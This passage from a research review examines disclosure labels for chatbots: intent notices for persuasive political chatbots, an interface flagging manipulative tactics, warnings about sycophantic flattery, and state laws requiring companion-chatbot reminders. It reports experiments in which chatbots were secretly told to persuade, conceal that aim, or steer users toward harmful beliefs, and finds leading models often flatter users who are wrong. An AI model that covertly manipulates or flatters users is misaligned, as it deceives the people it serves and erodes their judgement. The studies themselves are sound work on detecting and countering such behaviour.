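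The disclosure probably works better on people who take it in. Only 79% of those who saw it remembered it correctly at the end. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers estimated that it reduced persuasion by about 8.6 points among people who noticed it. The benefit seems to extend across topics, since the estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 issues. But this does not show that the disclosure works on every topic, because only about eight people in each group discussed any one issue and the method pulls each issue's estimate towards the overall average.

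### Accurate arguments lose influence too

Halving a chatbot's influence protects people only if that influence was harmful. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an automated procedure to find and check 12,681 factual claims in the chatbot's messages, and it rated 95.7% of them accurate. The intent disclosure therefore mostly reduced the effect of true statements.

True statements can still mislead when they all support one side, and the chatbot had instructions to persuade people rather than give a balanced account. Users who discount a one-sided case are being sensible. But the experiment can't show whether people who saw the disclosure formed better-founded opinions, or whether they would have discounted the chatbot's arguments more if many of its claims had been false.

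A related experiment shows more clearly that doubts about a chatbot's motives can keep people from accepting accurate information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans each discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed the model to argue truthfully for the view that most academic economists share.

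On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning. It fell by 0.86 points among people who first read that ChatGPT was biased against their political party, alongside a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from the other side. The warning reduced the correction by 28% (16% to 40%). As in the British experiment, people who had read the warning wrote more and argued more.

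This warning was about bias and did not reveal the model's actual instructions, so it could be given just as easily about a neutral chatbot as about a biased one. A politician who dislikes what a chatbot tells voters could make it less persuasive by claiming that it works for the other party. An intent disclosure at least has to be true if somebody checks it.

### Flagging tactics during the conversation

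A notice at the start of a chat can state the chatbot's goal, but the user still has to work out how each reply serves it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that points out manipulative tactics as they occur.

They recruited Americans who wanted advice from an AI chatbot, and analysed the results for 488 of them. Participants knew from the start that their adviser was an AI. Each chose a question from topics on which they had reported relatively weak beliefs and little confidence, then sent the chatbot seven to ten messages. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief. If someone asked about managing money, for instance, it might encourage them to take large risks. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery, false urgency and appeals to authority.

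After the chatbot's third reply, 238 participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply showed whether it used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. If participants clicked on the reply, the interface highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might affect them and what hidden aim it might serve. A summary counted the tactics used over the whole conversation. The other 250 participants talked to the same chatbot without any of these features.

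Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. The confidence interval for this difference of about 12 points runs from 7.9 to 16.3, so the interface removed at least half of the chatbot's influence, and perhaps all of it. People who used the interface also rated the advice as more biased (5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.3) and trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5, compared with 5.0).

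Few of them confronted the chatbot. The researchers sorted all 1,927 messages from people who had the interface and found no resistance in 40.5%. Users disputed the substance of the advice in 28.4%, for example by explaining that it did not suit their situation, and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's goal, but this may be because people who were already persuaded had less to argue about.

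The 78% reduction is larger than the one from the intent disclosure card, but the experiments differed too much to compare the two methods. In this experiment, the chatbot gave harmful advice on personal matters, and the interface labelled it manipulative, which is a judgement as well as a disclosure. Some participants may have realised what the researchers hoped to see and reported less change than they felt. The researchers also tested all parts of the interface together, so the single warning after the third reply might account for most of the effect.

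A bigger obstacle to using such an interface is that it displayed the chatbot's own plan rather than detecting manipulation. Before each reply, the chatbot recorded which tactic and hidden aim it would use, and an operator who wanted to deceive people would not supply that record. Smith and colleagues had tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two people who labelled 100 replies agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), and a language model's labels barely agreed with theirs (0.01 to 0.11).

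An interface that relied on such a detector would miss many tactics and flag many innocent replies. The experiment doesn't show how people would respond to those false alarms, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot.

### Why disclosure can backfire with human advisers

Long before persuasive chatbots existed, economists and psychologists studied a similar kind of disclosure to intent disclosure, in which human advisers reveal their conflicts of interest. An adviser has a conflict of interest if she stands to gain from advice that may be bad for her client, as when a financial adviser earns a bonus for selling a particular fund. Professional codes and laws often require advisers to disclose these conflicts, in the hope that clients will take them into account.

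*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that such a disclosure can leave people worse off. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes the experiment. "Estimators" guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. "Advisers", who had better information about the jar, suggested a value. Some advisers earned the same as their estimator, while others earned more if the estimator guessed too high. Some estimators read a handwritten note disclosing this incentive to push guesses up, and others did not know about it.

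Advisers exaggerated more when their estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators allowed for some of the exaggeration, but not enough. As a result, the disclosure increased the advisers' earnings and reduced the earnings of the estimators it was supposed to protect.

Loewenstein and colleagues give two reasons why advisers behaved worse. Some expect people to discount their advice, so they exaggerate to make up for it. Others feel that misleading someone is more acceptable once she has been warned, because she is then responsible for looking after herself. Estimators, meanwhile, know that the adviser's figure is too high but not by how much, and any figure a person hears tends to pull her own estimate towards it.

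The disclosure can also put direct pressure on the person who receives it. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) paired strangers and had one advise the other on which of two lotteries to enter. Both people could see the prizes, and in a pretest 98% of people preferred lottery A. But most advisers won something only if their partner chose lottery B. Some of these advisers had to disclose this in a written note and then watched their partner choose.

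The table shows how many people chose the worse lottery after an adviser recommended it. In the third experiment, some people learned of the conflict from their written instructions instead of from the adviser.

| Experiment | No disclosure | Adviser disclosed | Outside source disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: small prizes | 53% | 81% | – |
| 2: larger prizes | 36% | 82% | – |
| 3: small prizes | – | 84% | 52% |

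The disclosure lowered trust, as intended. In the first experiment, people who had read the adviser's note agreed less strongly that she had put their interests first (2.9 out of 5, versus 3.4). But they felt more uncomfortable about turning her down (3.1, versus 2.6) and more inclined to help her. Once both people knew that the adviser would win nothing if her partner refused, the disclosure worked like a request for a favour.

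In related work, *Insinuation Anxiety*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, found that people worried that rejecting advice would suggest they thought the adviser was biased. This worry persisted whether or not the law required the disclosure, but it lessened when the disclosure came from an outside source.

### What is different about a chatbot

Someone who rejects a chatbot's advice doesn't disappoint anyone in front of her. She can decide in private, which also reduced the pressure in the lottery experiments, and people tend to feel less obliged to machines than to other people. In the British experiment, the disclosure came from the survey page, not the chatbot. All of this makes it less likely that people would follow the chatbot's advice out of politeness.

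But removing that pressure doesn't explain why the disclosure helped. When an outside source disclosed the adviser's conflict of interest, 52% of people still followed the bad advice, almost the same share as when nothing was disclosed in the first experiment. This comparison is approximate because the prizes differed slightly between the experiments, but it suggests that knowing about a conflict of interest did not by itself lead many people to make a better choice.

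A more likely reason is that the chatbot's card was unusually clear. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor who discloses a payment from a drug company leaves her patient to guess whether it has affected her advice, and she may not know herself. The card, by contrast, quoted the instruction to persuade and the instruction to conceal it, so people did not have to guess. The tactic-flagging interface went further and highlighted the manipulative phrases.

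This explanation also suggests that a vaguer notice, such as "this assistant may promote certain policies", would reduce a chatbot's influence much less. Revealing a motive evidently doesn't always halve a chatbot's effect. In the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning that the chatbot promoted sponsored books and labels on those books did not significantly reduce their sales. Warnings that a chatbot flatters its users have also had little effect on its influence.

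The chatbot experiments also left out the reaction that did the most damage in the coin-jar experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept the chatbot unaware of the disclosure to isolate the disclosure's effect on people. A real campaign would know about the notice on its own website and could change the chatbot's instructions. It might make the arguments more forceful, or have the chatbot admit its aim in a disarming way and then keep persuading. It could test many versions on real voters and keep the one that lost the least influence. The halving is therefore an estimate of the disclosure's effect before operators adapt.

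### A requirement to disclose intent

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose adding intent disclosure to the identity disclosure that the AI Act already requires. They base this on Regulation (EU) 2024/900, the EU's law on political advertising, which requires a political advertisement to be recognisable as one and to name its sponsor. If the sponsor uses personal data to choose who sees the advertisement, viewers must also be told the main targeting criteria and the reasoning behind them. The researchers say the regulation does not govern AI chatbots, but its approach could be extended to them.

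A notice on this model would tell a voter who is behind the chatbot on a campaign's website and that it is instructed to win her support. It might add that the chatbot uses her answers about her rent, age and worries to pick its arguments. Article 50 does not require the campaign to disclose these things.

The first weakness of this proposal is that the operator supplies the information. A campaign could claim that its chatbot "helps residents explore housing policy", and nobody reading the disclosure could tell that this was false. A misleading disclosure might even do more harm than none if it reassured people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit. An auditor would need to see the chatbot's instructions and check that the campaign was still using them. Foreign influence operations and fraudsters would be unlikely to comply.

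A chatbot's instructions don't always reveal what it will do, either. Smith and colleagues point out that training can give a model a tendency to steer people, even if no one told it to. A company could then publish the chatbot's instructions in full and truthfully state that they contained no hidden goal, while the chatbot still pushed users in one direction. An auditor would have to examine many conversations to catch this.

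Deciding which chatbots the rule should cover is also hard. A chatbot that argues for a single policy has an obvious aim, but the phone company's chatbot resolves a complaint and also recommends a more expensive contract. If the rule covered every chatbot whose operator has some interest in the user's choices, nearly all commercial chatbots would need a notice, and the notices would soon look alike.

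Participants in the British experiment saw the card once, with nothing else to look at for ten seconds. Someone who saw a similar card on every website would probably learn to click past it, as many people already do with cookie notices. The European Commission worries about the same habit with AI notices. No one has measured how quickly the effect of an intent disclosure wears off, and both the card and the tactic-flagging interface have been tested only in single sessions.

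Disclosing the intent to persuade would also hurt honest campaigns. People who saw this disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable than people who saw only the AI label did (by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale) and were more in favour of penalties against it (by 0.35 points). The AI label alone did not have these effects. A health agency that used a chatbot to encourage vaccination would face the same suspicion as a lobby group, even if all its claims were true. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also raise the possibility that people would turn against the cause itself or avoid such chatbots.

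Weak enforcement would make this worse. In the experiment, a campaign that disclosed its aim moved opinion by 6.3 points, and one that didn't moved it by 12.6. If regulators rarely caught campaigns that failed to disclose their aim or lied about it, the rule would halve the influence of honest campaigns without reducing that of dishonest ones.

Giving people something to compare the chatbot with could make the disclosure more useful. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study in which people hardly discounted advice from a single biased adviser, even when they knew of the bias. They gave it less weight when they also heard from an unbiased adviser, but only if both pieces of advice came at the same time, the biased advice was clearly biased, and people knew which adviser had the conflict of interest and which did not. A campaign's chatbot could meet some of these conditions by showing an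 independent summary of the policy next to its own arguments, though somebody would have to write that summary and voters would have to trust it.

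## Warnings on chatbots that flatter or befriend the user

A chatbot can mislead people without being told to promote a cause. Language models often agree with users and flatter them even when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. If a woman asks a chatbot whether she treated her sister unfairly, it may answer that she did nothing wrong. She has little reason to question an answer in her favor.

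Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the forum had decided they were. On average, eleven leading models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of these cases.

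In one of their experiments, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved. Those whose chatbot took their side felt 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. These figures combine the effects of flattery and criticism, because no group had a neutral chatbot. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

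Cheng and colleagues also tested whether it matters who people think is flattering them. They had 801 people imagine themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. Some read that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of them. People rated the supposed human 1.09 points higher for moral trust (belief in the adviser's integrity) and the quality of the reply 0.64 points higher. But the stated source made no significant difference to how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends.

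In that experiment, flattery raised people's belief that they were right by 1.55 points. The experiment compared replies labelled as coming from an AI with replies labelled as coming from a human, and no group read an unlabelled reply. Judging from the width of the published interval, the label could have changed flattery's effect by nearly half a point, or about 30%, without the difference being statistically significant.

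### Three banners above the same chatbot

Some of the same researchers then tested warnings in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and not to suggest any action unless the user asked about one, so it was unlikely to bring up an apology unprompted.

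One group saw no label. The other three each saw a different banner, which stayed above the chat for all eight rounds. The simplest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." Another said that the chatbot was AI and might agree with users and validate them even when they were wrong. The longest repeated that warning and added that such behaviour had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

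The table shows how each banner changed people's answers compared with no label, in standard deviations. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Plain AI label | Sycophancy warning | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | Under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its ability | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
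| Likelihood of using it again | Under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The plain label had no significant effect on any measure, probably because most participants already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Both warnings significantly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, how objective they thought it was and their interest in using it again, but neither significantly changed how right people thought they were or whether they meant to make amends.

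Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between how people perceive an AI and how much it influences them. The longest warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they were right by 0.09. Only the first result was significant, but the two effects are almost the same size, so the raw figures support that description less than the significance tests do.

The warnings seem to have reduced trust more than they reduced users' belief that they were right. This gap looks more convincing when the reductions are compared with flattery's effects in the earlier live-chat experiment, which used much the same procedure. By a rough calculation from that experiment's published intervals, flattery raised moral trust by about 0.27 standard deviations and users' belief that they were right by about 0.6. The warnings therefore removed about three-fifths of the extra trust but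 only about a seventh of the extra belief. The second figure is uncertain, because the data are compatible with anything from no reduction to a reduction of about a third.

The result for willingness to make amends is even less certain. Flattery had reduced this willingness by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the shorter warning could have restored as much as two-thirds of what was lost. The researchers had decided in advance that the smallest improvement that would matter was 0.15 standard deviations. The data do not rule out that either warning weakened people's belief that they were right by that much, or that the shorter one increased their willingness to make amends by that much. The paper's finding that warnings do not "reliably" reduce the influence of flattery is accurate, but the data do not support the stronger claim that warnings do not reduce it.

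However, Ibrahim and colleagues cite similar evidence from an experiment by Marvel and Ju, in which warnings did not stop flattering chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions.

### Why distrust may not help

Ibrahim and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap, and each one predicts something different.

Flattery may influence people through their feelings, while a warning changes only their considered opinion of the chatbot. Neither warning significantly reduced how far people felt understood, validated and cared for. The researchers cite a 2010 study by Chan and Sengupta, who found that flattery still affects people who recognise it as insincere. But an experiment by Cheng and colleagues is some evidence against this explanation. They gave 804 people approving or disapproving replies in either a warm, humanlike style or a neutral, machinelike one, and the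 style made no significant difference to how right people felt. Warmth of tone may matter less than approval itself, which can feel good even when expressed coldly. Researchers could test this by comparing a chatbot that kindly tells people they were wrong with one that tells them bluntly. If feeling cared for drives the effect, users of the kind chatbot should end up more convinced that they were right.

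Alternatively, people may believe the warning but think it applies to others, which psychologists call the third-person effect. A user who sees a banner saying that a chatbot "may" agree with people can still conclude that it agreed with her because she was right. By contrast, the card that halved a persuasive chatbot's influence in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* stated that the chatbot had instructions to change the reader's opinion. A warning about the user's own conversation would test this explanation. For example, it might show her that the same chatbot sided with her sister when given her sister's account of their quarrel. If general warnings fail because users think they apply to others, this one should work.

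The third explanation is that a warning makes people feel they understand how the chatbot works, which makes them more confident about relying on it. If so, people who have read a warning should rate themselves as better at spotting flattery, and those who feel most confident should be the most easily swayed. A short test that shows people how often they miss flattery should also make the warning more effective.

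A simpler reason may also be that a warning tells users to doubt the chatbot's verdict but gives them no other verdict to consider. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person's perspective, and a banner does not supply that perspective. This would explain why people could trust the chatbot less and still feel just as right, since they already had some sympathy for their own side before the conversation. Researchers could check by showing some users the warning alone and others the warning with a summary of how the quarrel might have looked to the other person.

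Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the chatbot along similar lines, so that it presents several perspectives or asks questions before it validates the user. Companies may be reluctant to make these changes, because the people in these experiments preferred the chatbot that flattered them.

### AI labels and feeling heard

People also turn to chatbots for comfort, and an AI label can reduce that comfort. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, describe an influential study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024). Participants wrote about a difficult situation in their lives and received a reply from either Bing Chat or a person. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but only when they believed a person had written them. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes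 a similar study in which people felt equally heard by an AI and a human when both were accurately labeled. The quality of the AI's reply apparently offset the negative effect of its label.

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* also found that people rated medical advice as less empathetic when its label named an AI instead of a human author (d = 0.27).

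More recent results are mixed. Festor and colleagues asked people to rate advice to someone facing a possible break-up, half of it written by GPT-4 and half by people. In their first experiment, with 641 participants, labelling the author as an AI or a human had no significant effect on how people rated the advice for quality or empathy. But the researchers used a strict threshold for significance, and the average rating was lowest with the AI label in all eight comparisons. They also excluded 288 people, nearly a third of the original sample, who could not remember what they had read about the author.

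In the second experiment, the researchers repeated the label on every page, next to a robot or human icon. The analysis included 500 participants. This time the AI label lowered ratings of quality from 3.91 to 3.60 out of 5, and ratings of emotional empathy (the sense that the author shares the reader's feelings) from 3.41 to 3.08. Participants still rated GPT-4's advice as better overall than human advice, whatever the label. A conspicuous label therefore seems to reduce perceived empathy slightly. The reduction might be larger for a person who needs support, because none of these participants were in distress and the advice was for somebody else.

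These results are consistent with the banner experiment, where the plain AI label did not make people feel any less understood. Yin and colleagues compared people who thought a human had replied with people who thought an AI had. Most chatbot users already believe they are talking to an AI, especially those who have talked to an AI companion every evening for months, so a label does not change that belief. The dispute about companion chatbots is over the effect of repeatedly reminding these users that the companion is not human.

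### Reminders that a companion is not human

Two American states require such notices. New York's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) covers every user of an AI companion, while California's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, requires repeated reminders only for users the operator knows are minors.

| | New York | California (SB 243) |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 2025 | January 2026 |
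| Notice for adults | At the start of a conversation, at most once a day | Only if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human |
| Repeated reminders | Every three hours of continuing use, for everyone | Every three hours of continuing use, for known minors |
| Content of the reminder | The user is not communicating with a human | The chatbot is not human, and the user should take a break |

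New York and California also enforce their laws differently. According to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, New York's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. Under California's SB 243, anyone harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The California law does not apply to bots that companies use only for customer service.

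The two laws have quite different rules for a user who already knows her companion is an AI. California requires no notice if she is an adult, because nobody has misled her. New York requires reminders anyway, which makes sense only if a reminder can do something other than inform. Neither law guarantees frequent reminders. In New York, someone who talks to a companion for half an hour six times a day might see only one notice a day, because she never reaches three hours of continuing use.

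California has since gone beyond reminders. On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which OpenAI supported. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. The law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A time limit works whether or not a teenager pays attention to a notice. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

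### The dispute over reminders

The New York legislator Alex Bores argued in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) that reminders interrupt a user's growing attachment to a chatbot. He accepted that users know they are talking to an AI, but worried that they still begin to treat it as a person with emotions. The finding that AI labels tell most chatbot users nothing new does not refute this argument, which depends on whether users keep in mind during a conversation that they are talking to an AI, not on whether they would say so if asked.

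In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued against reminding people that they are talking to a chatbot. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the paper. The two researchers cite several studies in which people in relationships with chatbots became strongly attached to them despite knowing they were not human. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* calls this state "dual consciousness" and quotes a user of the companion app Replika who knew the companion was an AI but wrote that "she does genuinely make me happy".

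Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think reminders could strengthen attachment. People may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, and confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer to them. Interviews in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) give this some support. Almost all participants regarded a chatbot's empathy as a programmed simulation, which made sensitive subjects less embarrassing for some to discuss but made the conversation less worthwhile for others.

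But this objection is hard to reconcile with the first one. If users already know that the chatbot is not human, they already have that reason to confide in it, and a notice gives them no new one. A reminder could increase confiding only by bringing the fact to mind, which is also how Bores expects it to weaken attachment. The two sides therefore predict opposite reactions to being reminded, and no one has measured which occurs.

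Their third objection is that reminders may hurt lonely people. Some users take comfort in a companion chatbot but are also sad that it isn't human. Laestadius argues that telling an isolated person that her only source of support isn't a person may make her feel even more alone. The two researchers warn that in the most extreme cases reminders could encourage suicidal thoughts, and they mention a young person whose final message expressed a wish to join a chatbot. That message shows how strong an attachment can become, but it isn't evidence that a reminder contributed to the death.

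Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to do less harm in less emotional conversations. They want research on when a chatbot should send one, and do not want to abolish reminders. New York's three-hour timer runs regardless of what the user is talking about, so a reminder could appear in the middle of a conversation about a bereavement.

### Studies that last for weeks

Attachment grows over weeks or months, but the labelling experiments described above each measured people's reactions in a single session. No published experiment seems to have compared companion chatbot users who saw reminders for several weeks with users who saw none. Michigan State University (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo were still calling for research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and what wording works best.

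*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reviews several longer studies of how people's relationships with chatbots develop. Croes and Antheunis had people talk to a chatbot seven times over three weeks, for five minutes each time. Participants liked it less as time went on, confided in it less, and did not come to see it as a friend. But Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzæg followed 28 fairly new users of Replika for 12 weeks and found that relationships formed gradually, much as they do between people. In another study, participants became slightly less lonely over five weeks but also spent slightly less time with other people.

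The difference between the first two studies may come from who took part, since the Replika users had chosen their companion. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) suggests this matters. People who already had an AI companion used an unfamiliar chatbot for four weeks. At first they saw it much as they saw their own companion, but by the second week the gap between the two had widened significantly on 16 of 22 measures. An experiment that gives people a new chatbot and then reminds them it isn't human might find no effect because they haven't become attached to it.

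A better test would randomly assign existing companion users to receive reminders or not, and follow them for months. It would measure loneliness, distress and time spent with other people as well as attachment. It would also need enough isolated users to show whether reminders harm them, because a small benefit to most people could hide serious distress among a few. California's reminder combines a statement that the chatbot isn't human with a suggestion to take a break, so a further group should see only the suggestion. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from the interruption, and the statement could be left out for people it distresses.

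Companies that run companion apps could also use their existing records to study the effect of reminders. New York's reminders began for everyone on the same date, so researchers could use difference-in-differences, as Wang and Liang did for Kickstarter, comparing users there with users in states without such a rule. The records would show whether people talked to their companions less after the reminders began, but not whether they felt better or worse.
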